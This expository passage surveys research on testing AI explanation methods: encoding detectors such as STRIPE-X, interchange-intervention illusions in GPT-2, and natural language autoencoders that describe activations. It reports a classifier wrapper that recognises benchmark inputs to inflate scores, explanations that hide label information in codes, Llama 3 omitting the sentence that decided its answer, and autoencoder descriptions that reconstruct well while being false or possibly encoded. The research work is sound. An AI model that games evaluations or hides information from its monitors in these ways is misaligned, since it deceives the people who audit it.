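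The proof that STRIPE-X is a strong detector shows that, for any explanation that encodes and any that doesn't, a large enough α ranks the one that doesn't encode higher. It doesn't provide a single α that works for every pair, because the hidden information can be arbitrarily small. With α = 20, an explanation that encodes still ranks higher if its hidden information is less than a twentieth of its lead in the EVAL-X score. It is also debatable whether strong detection is always desirable, because it ranks "always c", which tells the reader nothing about the label, above an informative explanation that encodes only slightly.

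### Cats and dogs

Puli and colleagues tested the scores on pictures made of four quarters. Two quarters show a color, and the other two each show a photograph of a cat or a dog. If the color is blue, the label is whether the upper animal is a dog; if it is red, the label is whether the lower one is. ROAR's score here is the retrained network's average error in nats, so higher is better in every column.

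| Explanation | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The color and the animal it points to | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| One of the color quarters, chosen to signal the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The quarter whose own prediction best matches that for the whole picture | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The animal that the color points to, without the color | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

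ROAR gives two of the codes the same score as the best explanation. EVAL-X ranks the best explanation first but places the same two codes above the explanation that always shows the lower animal. Only STRIPE-X scores all three codes below both of the other explanations and below −0.69.

The last code fails the test only because the penalty has a large weight. Its penalty is 0.46, which at a weight of 20 means an estimated 0.023 nats of hidden information. The puzzle has the same structure as the three bits, and the best explanations have almost the same EVAL-X score (−0.34 and −0.33), so the estimate should be near 0.10. The network probably missed most of the hidden information. With a weight of 10, the code would have scored −0.64 and passed the −0.69 threshold. Puli and colleagues report that a weight of 20 separated the known codes from the known non-codes in all their experiments, but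 someone auditing an unfamiliar explainer would have no known codes for calibrating the weight.

### REAL-X encodes too

REAL-X trains its predictor in the same way as EVAL-X, so its selector is trained to maximize the EVAL-X score minus a penalty for the size of the selection. Since EVAL-X detects codes only weakly, this training can produce one.

Puli and colleagues confirmed this by limiting REAL-X to one feature. Its selections matched the code that hides the deciding feature for at least 80% of inputs in two simulated tasks similar to the three-bit example, and for every picture in the cats-and-dogs task. For the simulations, Puli and colleagues computed the best selection for REAL-X's objective directly instead of training a selector, so the problem comes from the objective, not from poor training.

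The code can score highest even without a hard limit on the number of bits shown. Suppose REAL-X can show any number of the three bits, with a penalty of λ for each. Showing c and the bit it points to scores −0.33 − 2λ, the code scores −0.44 − λ, and showing nothing scores −0.69. The code scores highest when λ is between about 0.12 and 0.25. With a smaller penalty, REAL-X does better by including c.

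This probably explains why the evidence on REAL-X seems contradictory. REAL-X always included the deciding feature in the artificial datasets, and Ellinson and colleagues list it as free of leakage. But in those tests the number of features it could show was not fixed, and the penalty for showing more was evidently low enough for it to include the deciding one.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, reached the same conclusion as Puli and colleagues with a test that needs no estimated probabilities. Their task has ten random bits in five pairs, and the label is the square of the number of pairs in which both bits are 1. Because they knew every probability, they could calculate the lowest error that any selector without leakage can achieve for a given average number of features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X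 and a fourth method, TabNet, all had lower errors than this, which is possible only with leakage. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from only two features. This is very strong evidence of leakage on this task, but the calculation is feasible only for small problems with known probabilities.

Oosterhuis and colleagues also use a stricter definition, under which a selection leaks if it reveals anything about the hidden features, even something unrelated to the label. Suppose the three-bit example had a fourth bit d, unrelated to the label, and the explainer showed a when d is 1 and b when d is 0. This explainer doesn't encode by Puli and colleagues' definition, but it leaks d by the stricter one. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has no leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the features in it.

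SUWR, the method Oosterhuis and colleagues propose, meets this condition by revealing features in steps. At each step, it uses only the values already revealed to choose what to reveal next or whether to stop, and it can't hide a feature again once revealed. For the three bits, it could reveal c first and then a or b. It has to make the first choice without seeing any values. They prove that this is unavoidable in at least one case. If an explainer must show exactly one feature and all combinations of values are possible, it can't adapt its choice to the input without leaking. On the artificial datasets, SUWR always found the deciding feature and at least 97% of the relevant ones, though in one dataset 20% of the features it selected were irrelevant.

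### Explanations written by Llama 3

Puli and colleagues also used STRIPE-X on explanations that weren't trained to score well. They generated 10,000 short movie reviews, each with one adjective for the writer's day and one for the movie. The second sentence was either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives", which determined which adjective applied to the movie. They asked Meta's language model Llama 3 to judge each review's sentiment and pick the words that explained its judgment.

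In one review, the day was "resplendent" and the movie was "hollow". Llama 3 selected only "hollow". When the second sentence reversed the adjectives, the model selected only "resplendent". In over 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the movie and left out the sentence that determined which adjective did. A reader of these explanations would conclude that only the adjectives mattered.

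The EVAL-X score was −0.497 and the hidden information was 0.114, which gives a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. Two fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, a small language model, supplied the probabilities. The calculation covers only the five most common selection patterns, which account for 8,136 of the reviews.

The omission is clear from the examples even without the score, but the prompt may have encouraged it by giving Llama 3 conflicting instructions, to select "as few words as possible" and to include all the words it had looked at. A model that prioritizes the first instruction will drop whatever seems like background. The test covered one prompt, one artificial kind of review and one model from 2024, so it doesn't show how often other models leave out what decided their answer. It does show that an explanation can encode even when no training rewards encoding.

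### Models built to score well

These tests assume that the people who build a model and its explanations aren't trying to beat the test. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when they are. It starts with *comprehensiveness*, a score from ERASER, a widely used benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. The score is the model's confidence in its answer given the whole text, minus its confidence in the same answer given the text without the explanation's words. If the confidence falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the score is 0.3.

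Because a text with its key words missing is easy to recognize, Hsia and colleagues wrapped the classifier in a program that detects whether its input is a whole text, only the explanation's words, or a text without those words. For whole texts, it returns the classifier's usual answer. For texts with the explanation removed, it reports a confidence of 0 in the original answer, which raises the score from 0.3 to 0.7.

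On movie reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of explanations based on attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's performance. The explanations hardly changed, since the program recognized whole texts 99% of the time. Randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, higher than the best explanation method scored without it (0.38). A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence about a model whose developer had a reason to raise the score.

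Hsia and colleagues also found a way to pass the EVAL-X test without changing the classifier. For each review, they took the classifier's answer and selected the ten words in the review most typical of that answer in the training data. EVAL-X got 83.7% of the labels right from these words and 92.5% from longer selections, the same as the classifier. Jethani and colleagues had suggested looking for a sharp drop from the classifier's accuracy to EVAL-X's. Hsia and colleagues took this to mean a drop of 10%, so these explanations passed.

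The words in these explanations do indicate the sentiment, so they are less misleading than an explanation that encodes a digit's label in one pixel. But when a review contains both praise and complaints, an explainer that shows only the praise conveys the predicted sentiment by leaving out the complaints.

The result is compatible with the proof that codes never get the best EVAL-X scores, because the proof is about average log probability, and Hsia and colleagues used accuracy and a similar ranking measure. In the three-bit example, a reader who puts the probability at 70% and one who puts it at 90% guess the same label, so they are right equally often even though their log probabilities differ. When Puli and colleagues replaced log probability with accuracy, several codes got the highest possible score.

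The proof also assumes that EVAL-X has learned the exact probabilities. Hsia and colleagues' other method exploits EVAL-X's errors, which are artifacts in the evaluator rather than the explained model. Anyone with access to EVAL-X can try each word of a review and show one that produces the desired answer. Without access, they can train several copies on the same public data and combine their votes, which was enough to pass the test once the explanations had 50 words.

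In an extreme example from Puli and colleagues, the label depends on two bits, and the input also contains two columns of pure noise. Suppose a badly trained evaluator assigns probability 1 to label 1 when it receives only the first noise column, and probability 1 to label 0 when it receives only the second. An explainer that selects the first noise column for every input labeled 1 and the second for every input labeled 0 then gets a perfect score. STRIPE-X combines the EVAL-X score with a penalty that requires a second set of estimated probabilities, so errors in either set can affect its result.

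These tests apply only to explanations that select parts of the input. Puli and colleagues point out that a selection is sometimes the wrong kind of explanation. Suppose a model correctly names the athlete who won an event three years after her debut in 2021. Highlighting "3 years after her debut in 2021" explains little, while a sentence that works out the year and names the winner explains more. Such a sentence can also contain a code, but the definition of encoding doesn't cover it, because the definition compares the explainer's choice with the input values it chose, and a newly written sentence doesn't select any. Puli and colleagues leave free-text explanations to future work.

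## Learned searches for variables inside a network

Feature selections explain a network by pointing to parts of its input. Other explanations describe the steps between input and output. For example, one might claim that a language model stores the fact "the subject of this sentence is plural" in a certain *direction* of its activations. A direction is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the products gives the activation's value along that direction.

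### Swapping part of an activation

Much of the debate about such claims concerns unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John got to the shop, John handed some milk to". GPT-2 Small usually continues with "Mary". Earlier research suggested that it detects the name that occurs twice and predicts the other one. This algorithm needs a variable that records whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. To test whether a direction v holds this variable, a researcher

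1. runs the model on a *source* sentence that begins "When John and Mary", where the repeated name comes first, and saves the activation at one layer,
2. runs it on a *base* sentence that begins "When Mary and John", and stops at the same layer,
3. replaces the base activation's value along v with the source's value, leaving everything at right angles to v unchanged,
4. lets the rest of the network run and checks its answer.

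If v has length 1, the new activation is

a_base + (v · a_source − v · a_base) · v

The algorithm's variable is now set to "the repeated name came first", so the algorithm should rule out the first name in the base sentence, "Mary", and answer "John". If the network also answers "John", the swap counts as a success. The share of successful swaps is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or swap accuracy for short.

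*Distributed alignment search*, the method of Geiger and colleagues mentioned earlier, learns the direction instead of requiring someone to guess it. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the procedure, it rotates both activations, swaps the aligned part, rotates the result back and continues the run. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to minimize the sum, over many pairs of sentences, of

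−log p(answer the algorithm predicts | base sentence, swap from the source)

The network stays frozen during the search. A researcher usually chooses how many dimensions to swap, though a variant called Boundless DAS learns this number too. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes high swap accuracy to mean that the network faithfully implements the proposed algorithm. But the search is optimized to make the swap succeed, so it may find something the network does not normally use.

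### A path the network does not use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can happen when the learned direction combines a *disconnected* part, which differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, with a *dormant* part, which could affect the output but hardly varies on normal inputs.

The following example adapts their toy network. Suppose a layer computes two numbers, (d, s). The number d is +1 if the repeated name came first and −1 if it came second, but no later layer uses it. The number s is always 0, though later layers would respond if it changed. The real information r, also +1 or −1, bypasses this layer, and the output is

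r + 2s

The base sentence has r = −1 and activation (−1, 0), so its output is −1. The source has activation (1, 0). Take v = (0.707, 0.707), which lies halfway between the two axes. The source's value along v is 0.707 and the base's is −0.707, a difference of 1.414. The swap therefore gives

(−1, 0) + 1.414 × (0.707, 0.707) = (0, 1)

The output becomes −1 + 2 × 1 = +1, as the claim predicts. But swapping d alone gives (1, 0) and leaves the output at −1, because nothing depends on d. Swapping s alone changes nothing, because s is 0 in both sentences. Swapping the whole layer also leaves the output at −1. In the swap that produced +1, the difference in d moved s, which never happens in a normal run.

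Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They searched a block of 3,072 neurons in layer 8, which earlier research had found to contribute little to this task. The next matrix reduces these 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the possible directions have no effect on its output and are certain to be disconnected. For comparison, they also searched the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

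Without a swap, GPT-2's log-odds for the right name over the wrong one average 3.5, or about 33 to 1. The table shows the percentage of this gap that each swap removed. At 100% the two names are equally likely on average, and above 100% the wrong name is more likely, as it should be after a successful swap.

| Location | What the swap replaced | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
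| Neuron block | Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Neuron block | Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Neuron block | All 3,072 numbers | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream | Learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream | Learned direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream | The whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the neuron block, most of the effect depends on a part that cannot affect the output by itself, and swapping the whole block slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, all three swaps work. That direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the attention heads that copy the name are most sensitive, while unrelated directions would typically score about 0.03. (No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so here "disconnected"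 means that three of these heads ignore it.)

The test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences, so overfitting does not explain the result for the neuron block. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction in its activations, and its effect was even stronger. A random block has not learned to store anything, so this is strong evidence that a successful swap does not locate a learned variable.

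They found a similar effect for facts in the larger GPT2-XL. A swap along one direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. This may explain the earlier finding that researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that does not seem to store it.

### The reply and the disagreement

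Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept Makelov et al.'s algebra but reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations vary in many directions, and that there is no reason to expect a network's real representation of a variable to avoid every direction the next layer ignores. A direction that really represents the variable may therefore have a large disconnected part. They regard swaps that work through such parts as facts about the network's geometry, which interpretability methods should be able to discover.

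Wu and colleagues support this with the original toy network, which copies a number x to its output. Its hidden layer is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The third number, which carries x to the output, is the obvious good direction. Changing x from 1 to 5 along this direction changes the output to 5. When they remove the disconnected part of the direction, the output reaches only 1.8, so the good direction keeps 20% of its effect and fails the test for illusions.

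The 20% arises because the swap formula assumes a direction of length 1, and what remains after the removal, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is shorter. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 restores the full effect, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the problem worse. The test still fails in the toy network, because the illusory direction halfway between the first two numbers also keeps its full effect after rescaling. Without rescaling, it keeps 40%, more than the good direction. With only one output, the test cannot distinguish the two. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer can put the illusory direction in the good one's place.

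The reply also criticizes the experiments. It interprets a swap accuracy of 4.2%, for a model that gets 91.6% of the sentences right, as a failure to find anything. Earlier work by the same researchers on Alpaca, a larger language model, had reached about 85%, even on inputs unlike the training data. The reply also objects to measuring how much of the model's preference for the right name a swap removes. If the probability of that name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure shows a drop of about 50%, though the model's answer stays the same.

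That objection matters less for GPT-2, which starts with a strong preference. Removing 46.7% of a log-odds of 3.5 reduces the odds from 33:1 to about 6.5:1. The answer rarely changes, but the effect is not trivial, and Makelov and colleagues point out that several components usually send such a signal together. The criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so the search only had to find one that returned the source's answer. Wu and colleagues say that they would never train the method on one example, and that such a direction would probably fail on other facts.

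The two sides largely agree on the numbers. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on GPT-2, swap accuracy was 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the neuron block. They disagree about what a successful swap through a dormant path would mean. Makelov and colleagues think an explanation should identify what the network uses when it runs normally, so they see such a swap as creating a variable instead of finding one. Wu and colleagues treat it as evidence of causal structure that was already there. Makelov and colleagues consider a version of this view in which the block contains two real signals that normally cancel out. They find it implausible because their analysis suggests that nearly every block of this kind between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

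As with artifacts in image classifiers, whether a successful swap is enough evidence depends on the claim. It shows that changing the direction can control the answer, but not that the direction controlled the answer before anyone intervened. The failure of the whole-block swap is good evidence that the direction did not control the answer in GPT-2 before the intervention.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

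Both sides assumed that a variable occupies a direction or a flat subspace. Networks may store some variables in more complicated ways, so a researcher might use a more flexible, reversible map between activations and variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map has no other restrictions, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer can lead to every output.

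The proof uses the fact that if every input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can work out which two inputs are involved in a swap. The map can then act as a large lookup table, finding the algorithm's answer itself and supplying an activation that makes the network output it, so that the network only has to output the answer.

Sutter and colleagues then tried this with maps that gradient descent could learn. They used RevNets, neural networks whose computation can be run backward. In one task, the input consists of four groups of four numbers, and the network must determine whether the statements "groups 1 and 2 are equal" and "groups 3 and 4 are equal" are both true or both false. A trained network with three layers of 16 neurons was over 99% accurate. When they searched it for variables representing the two equalities, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in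 earlier ones, which would suggest that the variables are hard to find there. With a RevNet, swap accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. It also exceeded 80% in a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

Their other task used sentences about two people, such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learn the task, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them. The 100% scores mentioned earlier for untrained models come from this task and held for every size. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer RevNet achieved nearly perfect swaps at every stage, including before training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the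 task.

A map may exist but be hard to learn. When Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that stores the first group of numbers, every map's accuracy stayed near 50%. The RevNet could fit 1,000 training examples of this algorithm with over 99% accuracy, but it could not fit the full set of 1.28 million.

### Limits and controls

The obvious way to limit the search is to allow only rotations. In the Pythia experiments, the swap accuracy of rotations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as one would hope. But a rotation will miss a variable that the network stores in a curved or tangled form, and nobody has a principled rule for how much flexibility to allow, which is the dilemma in the paper's title.

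Testing on unfamiliar inputs reveals some maps that act as lookup tables. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the RevNet failed on the randomly initialized 410-million-parameter model, but its swaps still worked perfectly on the trained one. A *random-network control* repeats the whole search on a network with random weights. If both networks score equally well, the score probably comes from the map rather than from anything the trained network learned.

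Neither check is enough. The direction in GPT-2's neuron block worked on unfamiliar names. And Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found that even linear maps can connect two unrelated properties of a trained network. A linear map can stretch and skew as well as rotate, so it can measure the activation along one direction r and change it along another, w:

a_base + (r · a_source − r · a_base) · w, where r · w = 1

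A rotation has to measure and write along the same direction. In the example with (d, s), it can therefore raise the output by at most 2, which happens to be just enough to give the predicted answer. A linear map can measure d and write along (1, c) for any c, which raises the output by 4c. Setting c = 0.5 gives the predicted answer, and other values of c can give any other answer.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues added only a small linear map, acting on two dimensions, to an ordinary rotation. In one experiment, they searched for a map that would make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, so that "the woman next to the counter" would lead to "are". English has no such rule, but the search found a map that strongly shifted Pythia-1B's predictions in this way on unfamiliar sentences. A random-network control would probably not expose this map, because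 the map relies on a direction for verb number that the model has learned.

Nobody would believe the rule about gender, but a false claim about arithmetic is more tempting. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store the fact that 7 + 4 requires carrying a one. Swapping in this variable from 18 + 11, which needs no carrying, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then made two further checks:

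- **Removing the dimensions:** deleting the two dimensions from the activation reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence that the model does not need these dimensions, but not proof.
- **Asking for an absurd effect:** they trained new maps so that the same carrying information would change the answer by 1, 2 or any other number up to 9, instead of 10. Every version reached a swap accuracy of at least 96.6%. Carrying a one never adds 7 to a sum, so the success with 10 says little about how the model adds.

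The second check is especially useful because it tests the search on a claim known to be false. It does not show that Llama lacks a variable for carrying, because Llama could store one in a form these maps miss.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat the illusion in GPT-2 as a special case of their own finding. In their version, the direction that separates the inputs need not be disconnected, since the network may use it for something else. The direction that changes the output may also be active on other normal inputs. Looking for disconnected or dormant parts would therefore miss some of these maps. They also prove that rotations can produce such maps under stricter conditions.

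Another approach changes the answers used for training. Distributed alignment search needs the right answer for every swap, and Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that these answers usually come from an algorithm written before anyone studied the model. Their method needs no correct answers. On science questions, it followed the model's own answers better than a subspace trained on the correct ones, which matters because an explanation of a model should also cover its mistakes. A version also trained for control produced 94.8% of the answers the researchers requested in new cases. However, the arithmetic experiment shows that control this precise is possible through dimensions the model hardly needs.

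## Text explanations trained to reconstruct a model's internal state

Unlike distributed alignment search, a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) doesn't need someone to first propose a variable to look for. One language model describes an activation in English, a second rebuilds the activation from that description alone, and the two train together to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced NLAs in May 2026 at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and Chalnev independently developed a closely related method. Like CycleGAN, an NLA converts its input into another form and then rebuilds it, but the intermediate form is a few short paragraphs of English instead of a street map.

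### Training the two models

The describing model, or *verbalizer*, starts as a copy of the explained model. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the program inserts the activation at the point in the prompt where a word's own list of numbers would normally go. The rebuilding model, or *reconstructor*, is another copy, cut off after the layer that produced the activation. It processes the description, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into a guess at the original. Training minimizes

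loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is a description that the verbalizer wrote for it, and AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. The program scales every activation to length 1 first. Researchers usually report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If h̄ has length 0.6, guessing h̄ every time gives an average error of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so a loss of 0.16 means an FVE of 1 − 0.16/0.64 = 0.75. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that constant guess, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

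The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning instead, because it chooses discrete words and gradients can't pass through that choice. In the NLAs for open models, the program samples several descriptions of the same activation and makes those with lower reconstruction error more likely. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, the one with an error of 0.10 becomes more likely and the one with an error of 0.30 becomes less likely.

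A fresh copy of the explained model responds with nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never received one before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a snippet of text and lists the four or five features that matter most for predicting what comes next. It has no access to the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what a language model would be attending to. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

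During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from the warm start:

reward = −‖h − AR(z)‖² − β · (drift)

The drift is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. Bazzani and Mossing set β to 0.01 in their own NLAs. (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also apply a logarithm to the error. Informal experiments suggest that leaving it out slows training but gives better-written descriptions at the same FVE.)

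### What the loss leaves open

The loss compares two lists of numbers, and the text matters only as a way of getting from one to the other. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves how little this requires of the text. Take any reversible relabeling π, such as exchanging "dog" and "castle" wherever they occur. Let a new verbalizer write π(z) instead of z, and let a new reconstructor undo the exchange before it does anything else. The rebuilt activation is then

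AR(π⁻¹(π(z))) = AR(z)

which is the same as before. The loss and the FVE do not change, though every description of a text about dogs now mentions castles. Denamganaï concludes that no reconstruction score, however high, can certify what a reader gets from a description.

The drift penalty does discourage such an exchange, because after the warm start the verbalizer would rarely write "castle" for a text about dogs. It probably protects specific details less well. If the verbalizer cannot recover from the activation which of twenty names occurred in the text, it gives all twenty similar probabilities, and the penalty hardly favors the right one. The penalty keeps the text close in style to Claude's summaries, but nothing checks its claims against the facts. A false claim lowers the reward only if it moves the rebuilt activation further from the original or takes the place of a more useful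 claim.

The verbalizer can also score well by copying the source text, since the reconstructor is built from the same model and can recompute the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a complete copy is impossible because a description has fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the source texts are longer, but partial copying does occur. Bazzani and Mossing tried a version in which the verbalizer receives activations from twelve consecutive positions, and its descriptions shared a run of 11.2 tokens with the source on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. Copying a dozen tokens would earn most of the score, since a reconstructor that received only the last twelve tokens of the source, and no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, against about 0.8 for the full system.

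### Rewording the descriptions

In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. This is direct evidence that reconstruction can improve as the text becomes useless to people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the warm start for this reason. They think enough further training would probably lead to a hidden code anyway, though they have not observed one in runs with a warm start.

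They tested the finished NLAs by rewriting the descriptions and measuring how much FVE fell. Paraphrasing, translating into French and shuffling the bullet points lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran a similar test on the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Dingeto's score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is only as similar to the original activation as it would be to an unrelated one. The unchanged descriptions scored 0.84.

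| Change to the description | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Hide function words such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Hide content words | 4% |

These results are good evidence against a code in spelling, punctuation or exact phrasing, but much weaker evidence against a code made of false claims, because a good paraphrase preserves those claims. If "castle" stood for "dog", a French translation would use *château*, and a reconstructor built from a multilingual language model might well decode that as "dog" too.

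Removing contradictions from the descriptions did lower the FVE substantially, and so did cutting the descriptions to two or three sentences. The drop may have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected a drop, since both rewrites remove information, and do not count it as clear evidence of a code. But the result does mean that the reconstructor gets information from contradictory statements that an editor would delete.

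### True and false claims

An NLA's claims about the source text are easy to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model split the descriptions from the Opus 4.6 NLA into separate claims and compare each with the text. About 64% of claims about the general theme were true, compared with 28% of those that named a person, place or work and 24% of those about finer details. False claims were usually related to the passage's subject. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens were more often true.

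The researchers then deleted one claim at a time from the explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and among false claims, deleting one related to the subject worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, so the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of individual claims.

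Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction rewards closeness rather than truth. Naming the wrong Korean king still moves the rebuilt activation toward Korean history, which helps the reconstructor. True claims usually help more because they tend to be closest. If reconstruction rewarded truth itself, training should make false claims rarer, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat.

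In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs for three other models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They tracked an index that combines the share of claims the source text does not support with the number of writing faults. This index rose with FVE during training, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 respectively. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of claims. Some of these claims may be reasonable predictions about what comes next, which the text so far cannot support.

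The descriptions became more informative at the same time. Lek and colleagues asked a separate language model a question about the source text and gave it either the right description or the description of a very similar text with a different answer. The advantage of the right description grew from roughly 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. A description can be informative even when its details are false. For example, one source text gave the real name behind a stage name, and the description offered three invented names. A reader could gather that the passage was about someone's real name, but would be wrong to believe any of the three.

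### Starting from false descriptions

In August 2026, researchers reported the effects of deliberately using a bad warm start for Qwen2.5-7B. In their mildest test, every starting description ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping the reconstructor. When they had Claude write a love of Carthage into each description, only 0.6% still mentioned the city after 200 steps.

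For the main test, the researchers asked Claude to find the important features of each text and write something related to them but completely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers trained one NLA from descriptions like this and another from ordinary ones. A newer Claude model then judged the claims that each NLA made about 1,000 new texts. "Plausible" in the table means that a claim fitted the text, since nobody knows for certain what the activation encodes.

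| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two systems rebuild activations almost equally well, even though over 99% of the claims from the one with the false start are implausible. Denamganaï cites this result as evidence that explanations can reconstruct activations well without being accurate. Even with the ordinary start, reinforcement learning cut the share of plausible claims by almost two thirds.

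The first of the researchers' two explanations is that a few correct details are enough. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write only falsehoods, and that word strongly influences the activation at that position. The blog post *some observations about nla explanations* had also suggested that the final paragraph of a description matters most because it covers the last token. Reconstruction collapsed when researchers removed that paragraph but hardly changed when they removed the other two. An NLA whose warm start used only final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67.

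The other explanation is that the false claims are informative. They may share a theme with the text, as the Portuguese fishing villages share the theme of traditional crafts. Claude's falsehoods might also vary with the text in a regular way that a network can learn, which would be a hidden code.

The figure of 0.67 favors the first explanation, since it leaves little for the rest of the description to add. It does not rule out a code, because final paragraphs also contain invented claims about what comes next. A reconstructor trained from the ordinary start could help settle this, because it could not decode a code learned from the false start but could still use a correctly quoted last word.

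These results all come from one small model and a fifth of the documents Anthropic used. The NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more plausible claims even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61, so FVE is a poor guide to which of two NLAs is more accurate.

### Swapping in an independent reader

Dingeto searched for codes made of false claims. The basic test changes one claim in a description to a false or different alternative and measures how far the reconstruction score falls. If it falls by more than a set threshold, the claim is *grounded*, meaning the reconstruction depends on it. A claim that is both grounded and false suggests a code.

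Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and found that only 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and 4.2% at 0.02. The true share is probably higher, because in a check, the reconstructor detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. One language model used for the edits often changed more than the intended claim, which inflated the apparent share of grounded claims about sevenfold. Dingeto used another model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

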